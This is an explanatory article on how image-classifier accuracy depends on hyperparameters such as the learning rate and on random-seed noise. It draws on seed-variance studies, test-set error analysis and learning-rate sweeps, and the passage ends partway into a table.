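# How sensitive vision classifiers are to hyperparameters, and whether the best settings differ between runs

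## What is tuned, what varies by chance, and what is being compared

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights automatically from labelled pictures. Before training starts, a person or a search program must choose a much smaller group of settings, called hyperparameters, that govern how training proceeds. The best known is the learning rate. The usual measure of a trained classifier is accuracy, the percentage of new pictures it labels correctly.

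Accuracy depends on the hyperparameters, sometimes steeply. Practitioners can rarely work out good values from theory, so they train the same network many times with different settings and keep one that works. Accuracy also depends on chance, because training uses random numbers at several points, and two runs with identical settings usually end at slightly different accuracies. If someone tries twenty settings and one finishes 0.2 percentage points ahead of the rest, it is unclear whether that setting is better or just had a lucky run.

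### One training run

Training normally begins with random weights. At each step, the computer runs a new random batch of training images through the network and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network assigns low probability to the correct labels. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. With 45,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 450 steps, and a run of 200 epochs takes 90,000.

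The learning rate, η, sets the length of the steps. PyTorch's *SGD*, the implementation in a widely used software library for neural networks, updates the weights w in two lines (∇L is the gradient of the loss):

v ← μv + ∇L + λw

w ← w − ηv

The quantity v accumulates past gradients, and the momentum μ sets what fraction of v carries over to each step. At μ = 0.9, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to a step ten times as long as it would be without momentum, so learning rate and momentum can partly substitute for each other. The term λw is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. It is a form of regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting accidental features of its training images.

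AdamW, the main alternative to SGD, divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. In PyTorch's *AdamW* the update amounts to

w ← w − ηλw − ηm/(√s + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, s is a running average of its square (both with a small correction for the early steps), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weight decay here bypasses the averages and shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ at each step. The library's default values, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, give a shrinkage of one part in 100,000 per step. A learning rate of 0.001 under AdamW and one of 0.1 under SGD are therefore not two points on one scale. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a tuning guide from 2023, warns about exactly this: a learning rate under Adam and one under momentum SGD share a name, but their workable ranges typically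 differ by several orders of magnitude.

The learning rate η usually follows a schedule, often a cosine schedule, in which it falls from its starting value to nearly zero along half a cosine wave. "Learning rate 0.1" then refers to the starting or peak value. Most networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers flowing through the network to a standard mean and spread. If all the weights feeding such a layer double, its output stays the same, which changes how weight decay affects the network.

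As an example of current small-scale practice, Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a cosine schedule for 100 to 200 epochs. Huang trained two newer designs, ViT-Tiny (a transformer that cuts the image into patches) and ConvNeXt-Tiny (a modernised convolutional network), with AdamW for 300 epochs and heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

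Each such recipe sets many hyperparameters, and a tuner varies only some of them. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) varied eight for a ResNet-18: learning rate, the epoch at which the learning rate peaks, momentum, batch size, number of epochs, weight decay, label smoothing (a slight softening of the target labels) and one detail of the network's design. A configuration is one choice of value for every tuned hyperparameter, so in their search it is a list of eight values.

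### The images, and who may look at them

Most of the measurements use one of two datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The version of ImageNet that most papers use has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). One image changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10's test set and by 0.002 on ImageNet's validation set.

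In the textbook setup, the tuner trains each configuration on the training images, compares configurations by their accuracy on the validation images, and measures the chosen configuration's accuracy once, on the test images. Using separate test images guards against selection bias. The highest of several noisy validation scores is probably high partly because of luck, so it overstates how accurate the classifier will be on other images.

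Neither dataset fits this arrangement neatly. CIFAR-10 has no validation images, so a careful tuner has to take some from the training set; Huang held out 5,000. ImageNet has validation images, but the organisers withheld the test labels, and researchers came to commonly tune and report on the same 50,000 validation images. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, list well-known code that does this, including PyTorch's official ImageNet example, which scores the network on those images after every epoch and keeps the best saved copy. On CIFAR-10, they found that tuning directly on the test images, with a search over 30 configurations, added 0.08 to 0.18 points to the reported accuracy, depending on the network. That is a small effect, but many claimed improvements are no bigger.

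### Accuracy as a surface plus chance

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It fixes the initial weights, the order of the images, the augmentations and the dropout masks, which switch off random parts of the network during training. Google's guide notes that a seed does not normally control the order in which parallel hardware carries out arithmetic. Rounding errors depend on that order, so two runs with the same seed can still differ a little.

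Lourie and colleagues separate the two influences on a run's score with a short equation:

Y = g(x) + E

Y is the accuracy of one run, x is the configuration, and g(x) is the mean accuracy of that configuration over all possible seeds. E is the amount by which chance raises or lowers the run's accuracy relative to that mean. The original formulation uses the error rate, where lower is better; for accuracy, only the direction changes. The function g is the accuracy surface. With two tuned hyperparameters, it can be pictured as a landscape, with the two settings as map coordinates and mean accuracy as height. The standard deviation of E, written σ, is the run-to-run noise.

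Because g is defined as a mean, E averages zero by definition. The substantive assumption is that E has the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same σ, for every configuration. Lourie and colleagues tested this for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They took eight configurations from a random search of 1,024, evenly spaced in rank from poor to best, and trained each another 128 times. The scores were normally distributed for all but the worst, and σ was constant from the middling configurations upwards but larger for the worst ones. The equation is therefore a good description of the region a tuner cares about, but estimating σ from a badly chosen configuration may give too large a number.

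The seed is sometimes included in x. In their CIFAR-10 searches, Fregonara and colleagues tuned the initialisation seed along with the learning rate and the other hyperparameters, as some practitioners do. Such a search selects on E as well as on g.

It matters which images g refers to. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split a run's score into the method's average, an effect of the seed, and an error from scoring on a finite sample of images. Their metric is AUROC, which measures how well a model's scores separate two groups, but the argument also applies to accuracy. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but not the seed effect, which shrinks only when one averages over more runs. In practice every run is scored on the same test images. If those images happen to be easy, all configurations score higher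 together, and the effect cancels out of any comparison. The effect does not cancel if the images happen to suit one configuration better than another, and more seeds will not expose it because the new runs are scored on the same images.

The relationship between hyperparameters and accuracy is slightly different on the validation images and the test images. A tuner looks for settings with high validation accuracy in the hope that they will also have high test accuracy. Fregonara and colleagues explain that this works only if the real difference between two configurations is larger than the chance difference introduced by the choice of images. When two configurations are nearly tied, this condition fails, and one may score higher on the validation images while the other scores higher on the test images.

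### Three different questions

An invented example shows what the equation is good for. Somebody trains a CIFAR-10 classifier at three learning rates, with three seeds each, and gets the accuracies below. (The numbers are made up, but the scale is realistic: Huang's ResNet-18 averaged 94.68% over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points.)

| Learning rate (invented data) | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
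|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.60% | 94.90% | 94.54% | 94.68% |
| 0.1 | 94.97% | 94.70% | 94.73% | 94.80% |
| 0.2 | 94.48% | 94.55% | 94.86% | 94.63% |

Suppose the last column is g itself. (With real data it would only be an estimate, since the mean of three such runs is uncertain by about 0.1 points.) Someone tuning with seed 1 would choose 0.1, with seed 2 would choose 0.05, and with seed 3 would choose 0.2. But the setting with the best mean is 0.1, regardless of which seed they used.

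People tend to run three questions together when they look at numbers like these.

- How steep is g? Here, hardly at all: over a fourfold range of learning rates the mean moves by 0.17 points.
- How large is E? Within each row the scores spread over 0.27 to 0.38 points, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.18.
- Does the configuration with the highest Y also have the highest g? For seed 1 it does, and for the other two seeds it does not.

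The answer to one of these questions is poor evidence about the others. If the sweep included a fourth learning rate of 5, at which training collapses and accuracy falls to 60%, accuracy would look much more sensitive to learning rate, but it would be just as uncertain which of the three good settings is best. Even with a third of the noise, the winner would still change often if the leading settings were only 0.02 points apart. The third question depends on the gap between the leading configurations relative to σ, and neither a wide sweep nor a small σ reveals that gap by itself.

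The additive model can explain a table like this without assuming that each seed has its own best learning rate, which would have to be found again for every run. In this model, the underlying performance surface is the same for every seed, and chance changes the order of configurations that perform almost equally well. Choosing the wrong one loses 0.12 or 0.17 points.

The reported scores would also be too high. The three tuners would report 94.97%, 94.90% and 94.86%, but no setting in the table averages more than 94.80%. Even the tuner who picked the right learning rate would report too high a score, because a lucky run was part of the reason for picking it.

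### The true optimum and the observed winner

The true optimum is the configuration at which g is highest. The observed winner is the configuration that scored highest in one particular search. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, put a third configuration between them, the best one that the search actually tried. That splits the observed winner's shortfall in two:

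g(true optimum) − g(observed winner) = [g(true optimum) − g(best tried)] + [g(best tried) − g(observed winner)]

The first bracket is the shortfall from not trying the best settings, and a denser or wider search reduces it. The second is the shortfall from misjudging the settings that were tried, and more seeds or more validation images reduce it. In the invented table, the second bracket is 0.12 points for the tuner with seed 2. The first is unknown, since the best learning rate may well be 0.13, which nobody tried. A fixed computing budget forces a trade-off between the two, because each repeat of an old configuration takes the place of a new one.

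The winning configuration thus depends partly on chance, and its accuracy varies with the search that produced it. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured this variation in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They held the training seeds fixed and repeated entire hyperparameter searches 20 times, with up to 200 trials each, on five tasks, including CIFAR-10. On average, the results varied about as much as when only the initial weights changed. Schneider and colleagues later analyzed records from several large tuning studies, mostly on tabular data with a few image tasks. In about 10% of the searches that had at some point found a real improvement, the final winner did worse on new data than the default or the first configuration tried. In about 60%, none of the improvement was lost. Image classifiers with tens of thousands of validation images should be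 less prone to such losses than models tuned on small tables, where validation scores are much noisier.

Two methods, such as two networks or two optimisers, each have their own accuracy surface, and a fair comparison is between the highest points of the two surfaces. Google's guide therefore distinguishes the scientific hyperparameter, whose effect the experiment is meant to measure, from nuisance hyperparameters, which have to be retuned for each value of the scientific one. The learning rate is nearly always a nuisance hyperparameter. If a new network gets a careful learning-rate search while the old one keeps the value from its original paper, the comparison is between a point near the top of one surface and an arbitrary point on the other, and running more seeds will not correct that.

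## How much accuracy varies between identical runs

Whether a lead of 0.2 points means anything depends on σ, so a tuner should measure σ before comparing any two settings. The procedure is to pick one reasonable configuration, train it n times with a different seed each time, and compute the mean accuracy ȳ and the standard deviation

s = √( Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1) )

which is an estimate of σ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, σ translates directly into the differences that chance alone produces. Two runs of one configuration differ by 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, on average, and one pair in twenty differs by more than 2.77σ. At σ = 0.15 points, a typical value for a CIFAR-10 classifier near 94% accuracy, those figures are 0.17 and 0.42 points. So somebody who changes a setting that has no effect at all, and retrains once, will see a gain or loss of more than 0.42 points about one time in twenty.

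### Scanning ten thousand seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) made the largest early measurement by training a 9-layer ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) on CIFAR-10 with each of 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds per run. He then trained 500 seeds for a full minute each to check that the spread was not just caused by stopping early. Training from scratch on ImageNet would have exceeded his budget of 1,000 GPU hours, so he took three pretrained networks, gave each a new final layer, and continued training with 50 seeds. Two of the three came from self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels.

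| Picard's set-up | Runs | Mean | σ (points) | Lowest | Highest | Highest expected from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 89.01% | 90.83% | 90.91% |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 90.14% | 91.41% | 91.31% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.25% | 75.69% | 75.70% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, self-supervised | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 74.98% | 75.35% | 75.33% |
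| ImageNet, vision transformer, self-supervised | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 76.63% | 77.09% | 77.08% |

The last column is a calculation from the mean, σ and the number of runs. All n draws from a standard normal distribution fall below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. The average of the largest draw is therefore

n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the bell curve itself. For n = 10,000 this comes to 3.85, so the best of the short runs should lie 3.85 × 0.23 = 0.89 points above the mean, at 90.91%. Picard observed 90.83%. The maximum itself varies by about 0.07 points from one batch of 10,000 runs to another, so the shortfall is unremarkable. His worst seed was slightly worse than the same calculation gives (89.01% against 89.13%).

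Picard asked whether "black swans" exist, meaning seeds with radically different results, and answered yes: the gap of 1.82 points between his best and worst short runs would pass for a real improvement at a selective conference. The gap is real, but it needs no unusual seeds. Ten thousand draws from an ordinary bell curve span about 7.7σ, and 50 draws span about 4.5σ, so a range reported without the number of runs is nearly useless as a guide to σ. (Picard also concluded that some seeds are inherently better than others, which a spread of scores on one set of images cannot establish.)

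The same arithmetic applies to small numbers of runs, where it matters more in practice.

| Runs (n) | Expected best, above the mean | 95% interval for the true σ, as a multiple of the measured s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 0.84 to 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.88 to 1.2 |

Papers often use three runs, which is too few for a good estimate of σ, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs. If three seeds give a measured standard deviation of 0.05 points, the true σ could still be 0.3. Ten runs are enough to estimate σ to within a factor of two, and twenty give a good estimate.

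Picard's CIFAR-10 networks roughly matched the best of 2016, and he expected better training recipes to reduce the variation but not eliminate it. He suspected that his ImageNet results understated the variation, because every run started from the same pretrained weights. He called for a large-scale study with networks trained from scratch.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a similar 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times for 64 epochs each. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. Huang's 50 ResNet-18 runs in 2026 gave nearly the same standard deviation, 0.14, so better recipes seem to reduce the noise somewhat. On ImageNet, Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s from scratch and measured a standard deviation of 0.118 points around a mean of 71.0%. That is barely above Picard's 0.08 to 0.11, so the pretrained weights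 Picard's runs shared probably hid little of the variation.

### How σ depends on the configuration

Lourie and colleagues tested whether σ stays the same across hyperparameter settings by retraining a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with eight configurations. It was roughly constant across the six best, at about 0.12 points, in line with Jordan's value for a single good recipe.

With 128 runs per configuration, each σ is uncertain by about ±12%, so the experiment rules out large differences in σ between good settings but not small ones. The sample size also limits the check for normality. Lourie and colleagues plotted the scores against the values expected in a normal sample, and the points fell on a straight line. But the highest and lowest of 128 normal draws lie only about 2.6σ from the mean on average, so the plots are weak evidence about the more extreme scores that a scan of 10,000 seeds can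 reach.

Training length affects the variation between identical runs much more than the choice among good settings does. In Jordan's experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.56 percentage points after 4 epochs of training, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64, with each figure taken from 60,000 complete runs of that length. A tuner who measures this variation on 4-epoch runs to save compute could get a value nearly four times too large for 64-epoch runs.

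Jordan also found that σ does not depend on accuracy alone. He weakened the 64-epoch recipe in two ways, each of which lowered mean accuracy to about 87.5%. One version kept only a fifth of the training images, and the other kept all the images but dropped data augmentation. The version without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance of the other, so its σ was nearly twice as large. Jordan does not explain the difference. When tuning, it is therefore worth remeasuring σ after any big change of recipe, even if accuracy has hardly moved.

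### Where the randomness enters

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) divides the sources of variation between identical runs into two groups. Algorithmic sources are deliberate, such as random initial weights and batch order. Implementation sources come from the hardware and software, and include rounding errors in parallel arithmetic.

It would be natural to guess that the deliberate sources matter a lot and rounding hardly at all. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed that this guess is wrong. They gave each source its own seed, held all the others fixed, and trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, 100 times per source. Varying only the initial weights gave σ = 0.23 points. Varying only the data order gave 0.25, and only the augmentation 0.23. With every seed fixed, the rounding behaviour of cuDNN, Nvidia's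 library of neural-network routines, still gave 0.22. (A user can force cuDNN to be deterministic, at a cost of about 15% in speed.)

When all of these sources varied at once, σ was 0.26. If they had contributed independently, their variances would have added, and σ would have been about 0.47.

To explain the discrepancy, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, a difference in roughly the tenth decimal place. The altered network's accuracy differed from the unaltered network's by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both were near 90% again. Over 100 such runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for runs with entirely different seeds.

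Training amplifies any disturbance, however small, until two runs differ about as much as two runs of that configuration can. Adding another source of randomness therefore increases the variation very little. In linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, a one-bit change altered no predictions, but adding a single hidden layer restored the amplification.

The result has held up fairly well. Jordan repeated the experiment with 4,000 runs per condition and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all sources of randomness did. However, he noted that the amplification takes time. In 4-epoch runs, the standard deviation was 0.38 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.45 when all sources did.

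Newer studies of other kinds of model also suggest that the effects of different sources of randomness overlap. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of language models, varying either the initial weights or the data order alone produced around 90% of the full standard deviation of the loss, though with only five models per condition. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, varying a single source produced between 51% and 77% of the full spread, so the overlap was only partial.

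*Uncertain but Useful* (2025) reports an apparent exception on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Weight initialisation had the largest effect, lowering test accuracy to as little as 94%, while changing the random seed left it near 99%. Summers and Dinneen found that redrawing the initial weights on MNIST gave a standard deviation of 0.047 percentage points. A five-point drop is far larger than that, so the experiment probably varied more than the random draw of the weights.

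Fixing the seed therefore does little to reduce noise when comparing configurations. It can make a rerun repeatable, which helps with finding bugs. But changing the learning rate disturbs training far more than a one-bit change to one weight, so two configurations that share a seed are probably close to two independent draws. The same seed may also give different results on another machine. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026), a study of networks that classify the nodes of a graph, includes a rerun of the same seeds on a second machine. For one type of network, accuracies changed by 0.59 to 0.89 points on average, about half the difference expected between two unrelated seeds. Software versions may explain some of that change, since the comparison did not isolate the hardware.

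### Seed noise and test-set error

A finite test set is a separate source of error, and people often confuse it with seed noise. If a classifier has probability p of labelling a random image correctly, its score on N random images has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / N )

The binomial formula, which describes repeated coin tosses, also gives the standard deviation of measured accuracy. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, it is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points.

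To compare the two kinds of error directly, Bouthillier and colleagues also ran experiments with the hyperparameters held fixed, using the same five tasks and 200 runs for each source of randomness. They imitated a fresh dataset with the bootstrap, drawing a new training set at random from the available examples, with repeats allowed, and testing on examples left out of the draw. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Redrawing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. On the three classification tasks, the binomial formula roughly matched the variation from resampling, which suggests that most of it came from the limited number of test examples.

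The two errors differ because the binomial formula describes how one trained network's accuracy would vary across possible test sets, while seed noise is the variation in accuracy on one test set across training runs. Suppose a network labels the same 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly whatever the seed, and always gets the other 500 wrong. Seed noise is then zero. If it instead always gets 9,000 right and independently has a 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 1,000 right in every run, average accuracy is still 95%, but σ is 0.16 points. The binomial error is 0.22 points in both cases.

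The general relation follows from a little algebra. Let εᵢ be the fraction of runs that get image i wrong, and ε̄ the average of these fractions. Then

ε̄(1 − ε̄)/N = (1/N²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + Var(εᵢ)/N

The left side is the binomial variance. The sum on the right is the variance between seeds if a network's mistakes on different images are independent. The last term reflects differences in difficulty between images, which reseeding does not change.

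In Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs, errors on different test images were nearly independent. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the observed share was 21.83%. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the independent prediction by more than two percentage points. Summing the variance from each image as if errors were independent gives a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149, while the binomial formula overstates the variance about 2.5 times. This fits the "less than half" that Bouthillier and colleagues found by a different method.

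| Study and network | Images scored | Mean accuracy | Measured σ (points) | Binomial error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, ResNet-9, short runs | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Summers and Dinneen, ResNet-14 | 10,000 | 90.0% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Jordan, ResNet-9 | 10,000 | 94.42% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Summers and Dinneen, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 71.9% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Jordan, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 71.0% | 0.12 | 0.20 |

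Someone who can't repeat runs can use the binomial error as a rough ceiling for σ in ordinary training. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the random seed. For Jordan's CIFAR-10 recipe, even unlimited runs would leave about 0.18 points of uncertainty about accuracy on new images of the same kind, though much of that cancels when two configurations are compared on the same test set.

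Jordan then estimated how much the runs would differ on an unlimited test set by subtracting the variance expected from independent errors from the variance he observed. The remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.034 on ImageNet. Most of the observed variation therefore comes from which borderline images each network happens to get right.

This holds only when the training was long enough and the test images resemble the training images. The same estimate is 0.52 points after 4 epochs on CIFAR-10, and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes. For a user whose pictures differ from the training set, there may be real differences in quality between seeds that the usual test set does not show.

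### Vision transformers and other recent measurements

The large seed studies used convolutional networks, and there is less evidence about vision transformers. Picard's 50 fine-tuning runs in 2021 gave a standard deviation of 0.11 points, almost the same as for his ResNet-50s.

In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a transformer that examines an image in successive crops. They repeated the training with three seeds on five datasets of closely similar categories, such as car models and dog breeds, and in a separate study on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Their main ImageNet results come from single runs, and they treat margins below 0.1 points as ties. They also report that one saved network scored 82.124% on ImageNet in one evaluation set-up and 82.040% in another. This difference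 of 0.08 points, which arose without retraining, is close to one σ for ImageNet.

*PatchAdaNet* (2026) compares a transformer with a convolutional network, using 15 seeds for each. The task is harder than ordinary classification because the classes arrive in groups and the training images have no labels. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network scored between 64.8% and 67.0%, and the transformer between 63.8% and 65.1%. On CIFAR-100, the convolutional network ranged from 17.9% to 28.5%, with a σ of about 4 points, while the transformer ranged from 29.3% to 32.9%, with a σ of about 1.1. The transformer varied less on both datasets, but its σ on CIFAR-100 was still several times that of ordinary CIFAR-10 training.

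Changing the measure can affect the variation between runs even more than changing the network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no small alteration can change the network's answer. Over ten seeds, that share had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83%. Anyone tuning for a measure other than plain accuracy therefore has to estimate σ for that measure instead of using the σ from studies of accuracy.

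## How accuracy responds to the learning rate

The accuracy of a well-trained ImageNet classifier varies by chance by about 0.1 percentage points between runs, but changing the learning rate can change it by 75 points. In one 2026 sweep of a vision transformer, a learning rate of 0.001 gave 75.2% accuracy and a rate of 0.01 gave 0.3%, barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes. For this reason, people usually tune the learning rate before other hyperparameters.

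### Running a sweep

To run a sweep, a tuner trains the same network at several learning rates, keeps every other setting fixed, and compares the final validation accuracies. The rates should be spaced logarithmically, each a fixed multiple of the one before, because the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the current rate. Adding 0.001 to a rate of 0.001 doubles the size of every step, while adding it to a rate of 0.1 does almost nothing. A common approximation is to use 1, 2 and 5 in each power of ten (0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and so on), which covers the range from 0.0001 to 1 in thirteen runs.

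A sweep can locate the best learning rate only to within the spacing of its grid. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of language-model training, each rate was 2.99 times the previous one. A tuner who wants more precision can add values around the best one from the first sweep, which takes fewer runs than a fine grid over the whole range.

Learning rates are best compared in runs as long as the final training run. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate stays above a tenth of its peak for the first 80% of training, so a run stopped halfway has not reached the low rates at which much of the final improvement happens. A short run with its own complete schedule avoids that problem, but its best rate tends to be larger than a long run's. As a compromise, *Minibatch persistency* tests four rates with one seed and a quarter of the training budget, then runs the best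 two at full length with eight seeds.

If the best rate is the smallest or largest one tried, the sweep has not found the peak, and the tuner should extend the range until accuracy falls on both sides. Published work often skips this step. *Planning to Learn* (2026) swept a ResNet-50 from 0.0005 to 0.002, got the best result at the edge of the grid, and describes the network as not fully tuned. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole so that the update is equally strong in all the matrix's main directions. For the transformer ViT-B/16, AdamW did best at 0.0003, the smallest of four rates, and Muon did best at 0.001, the middle of three. AdamW's true best rate may be below 0.0003, in which case the comparison unfairly favours Muon.

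### Why small rates lose accuracy gradually and large ones fail abruptly

The typical curve of accuracy against learning rate climbs slowly from the left, reaches a peak, and then drops sharply. A loss with a single weight w shows why. Let

L(w) = ½hw²

where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent without momentum gives

w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

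After t steps, the starting value has been multiplied by (1 − ηh)ᵗ. This shrinks towards zero, the minimum, only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which means

0 < η < 2/h

Above 2/h, each step jumps over the minimum and lands further away than it started.

A real network has a great many directions with different curvatures. The most sharply curved direction sets the limit, and the flattest ones take longest to train. Take the loss ½(100a² + b²), which has curvature 100 along a and 1 along b, so the limit is 2/100 = 0.02. Starting from a = b = 1, where the loss is 50.5, a hundred steps give these results:

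| Learning rate | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1.36 |
| 0.002 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.067 |
| 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 0.021 | 9.5 billion |

Reducing the learning rate tenfold from its best value makes the result moderately worse, because progress along b slows in proportion. The best rate is risky to use because it is just below the limit, and raising it by 10% turns the best result in the table into complete failure.

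Momentum moves the limit, though less than one might expect. With the update from PyTorch's SGD, the weight follows

w(t+1) = (1 + μ − ηh)·w(t) − μ·w(t−1)

and this recursion shrinks only when ηh < 2(1 + μ). At μ = 0.9, the limit rises from 2/h to 3.8/h, while progress along flat directions becomes ten times faster.

The quadratic explains why progress is slow at small learning rates, but real networks also seem to reach worse solutions at those rates. In *How to decay your learning rate*, Lewkowycz (2021) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 at a constant rate of 0.02. Its error was 7.5 points higher than when the rate started large and dropped to 0.02 near the end. Training five times longer did not help. Without weight decay, the gap was only 1.2 points, so the effect depends heavily on regularisation.

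### Warm-up and decay

The learning rate and the curvature h both change during training, so the limit 2/h applies to their values at each moment. Curvature is often high in the first few hundred steps, when the weights are still random. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from near zero over the first epochs, so that the network can leave this region in small steps. The network may then train well at a peak rate that would have made it diverge at step one. If a sweep without warm-up fails above some rate, the cause may therefore be only the first few steps.

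Decay helps when the peak learning rate is too high. If the peak is twice what the network can tolerate, a cosine schedule brings the rate below the limit at the halfway point, and training can recover if the weights have bounced around but not diverged. Lewkowycz tested a scheduler that lowers the rate once the total size of the weights has shrunk, grown again and levelled off, which happens sooner when the rate is too high. On a ResNet-50, it beat the usual schedules at badly chosen rates, and at a rate of 40 it was the only one that converged. At well-chosen rates the choice of schedule mattered much less, with errors of 24.0% for step-wise decay, 23.8% for the automatic scheduler and 23.2% for cosine.

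Training without learning-rate decay lowers accuracy by several points. In *Planning to Learn*, a ResNet-50 reached 67.4% on ImageNet with a constant rate and 70.5% with cosine decay, averaged over ten seeds. The run-to-run standard deviation (σ), estimated from the standard errors, was about 0.54 points with the constant rate and 0.06 with cosine decay. With a constant rate, the weights keep changing substantially until the last step, so the final accuracy depends on where they happen to be when training stops. A tuner who measures σ on runs without decay could therefore get a value several times too high for runs with decay.

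### Two sweeps with numbers

The widest recent comparison is in *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (2026), a survey with its own experiments. It covers 23 optimisers on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. For each optimiser, the sweep multiplied the learning rate recommended in the original literature by 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 10. The table shows six of the optimisers, and a dash means that training failed.

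| Optimiser | Recommended rate | ×0.1 | ×0.2 | ×1 | ×5 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | 48.1% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| AdamW | 0.001 | 67.1% | 72.1% | 75.2% | 70.1% | 0.3% |
| NAdamW | 0.001 | 67.3% | 71.9% | 75.3% | 75.0% | – |
| Lion | 0.0001 | 63.2% | 71.1% | 76.3% | 72.3% | 66.0% |
| Adan | 0.0125 | 74.6% | 75.0% | 75.2% | – | – |
| Muon | 0.002 | 73.8% | 75.9% | 78.3% | 75.2% | – |

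The grid is too coarse to show exactly which learning rates come within 0.5 points of the best accuracy, but it does put bounds on the interval. For AdamW, the grid points on either side of the best one, 0.0002 and 0.005, both fall more than 3 points short, so the interval lies between them. If the accuracy curve bends downwards around its peak, straight lines between the measured points underestimate the accuracy in between, so the interval must include at least the rates from about 0.0008 to 0.0012. By the same reasoning, the interval for Muon is at least 0.0014 to 0.0026 and at most 0.0004 to 0.01, and for SGD it is at least 0.09 to 0.12 and at most 0.02 to 0.5.

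*Zeta* (2026) has a finer grid, for two sizes of vision transformer on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images.

| Network, optimiser | Accuracy at each learning rate | Rates tried within 0.5 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
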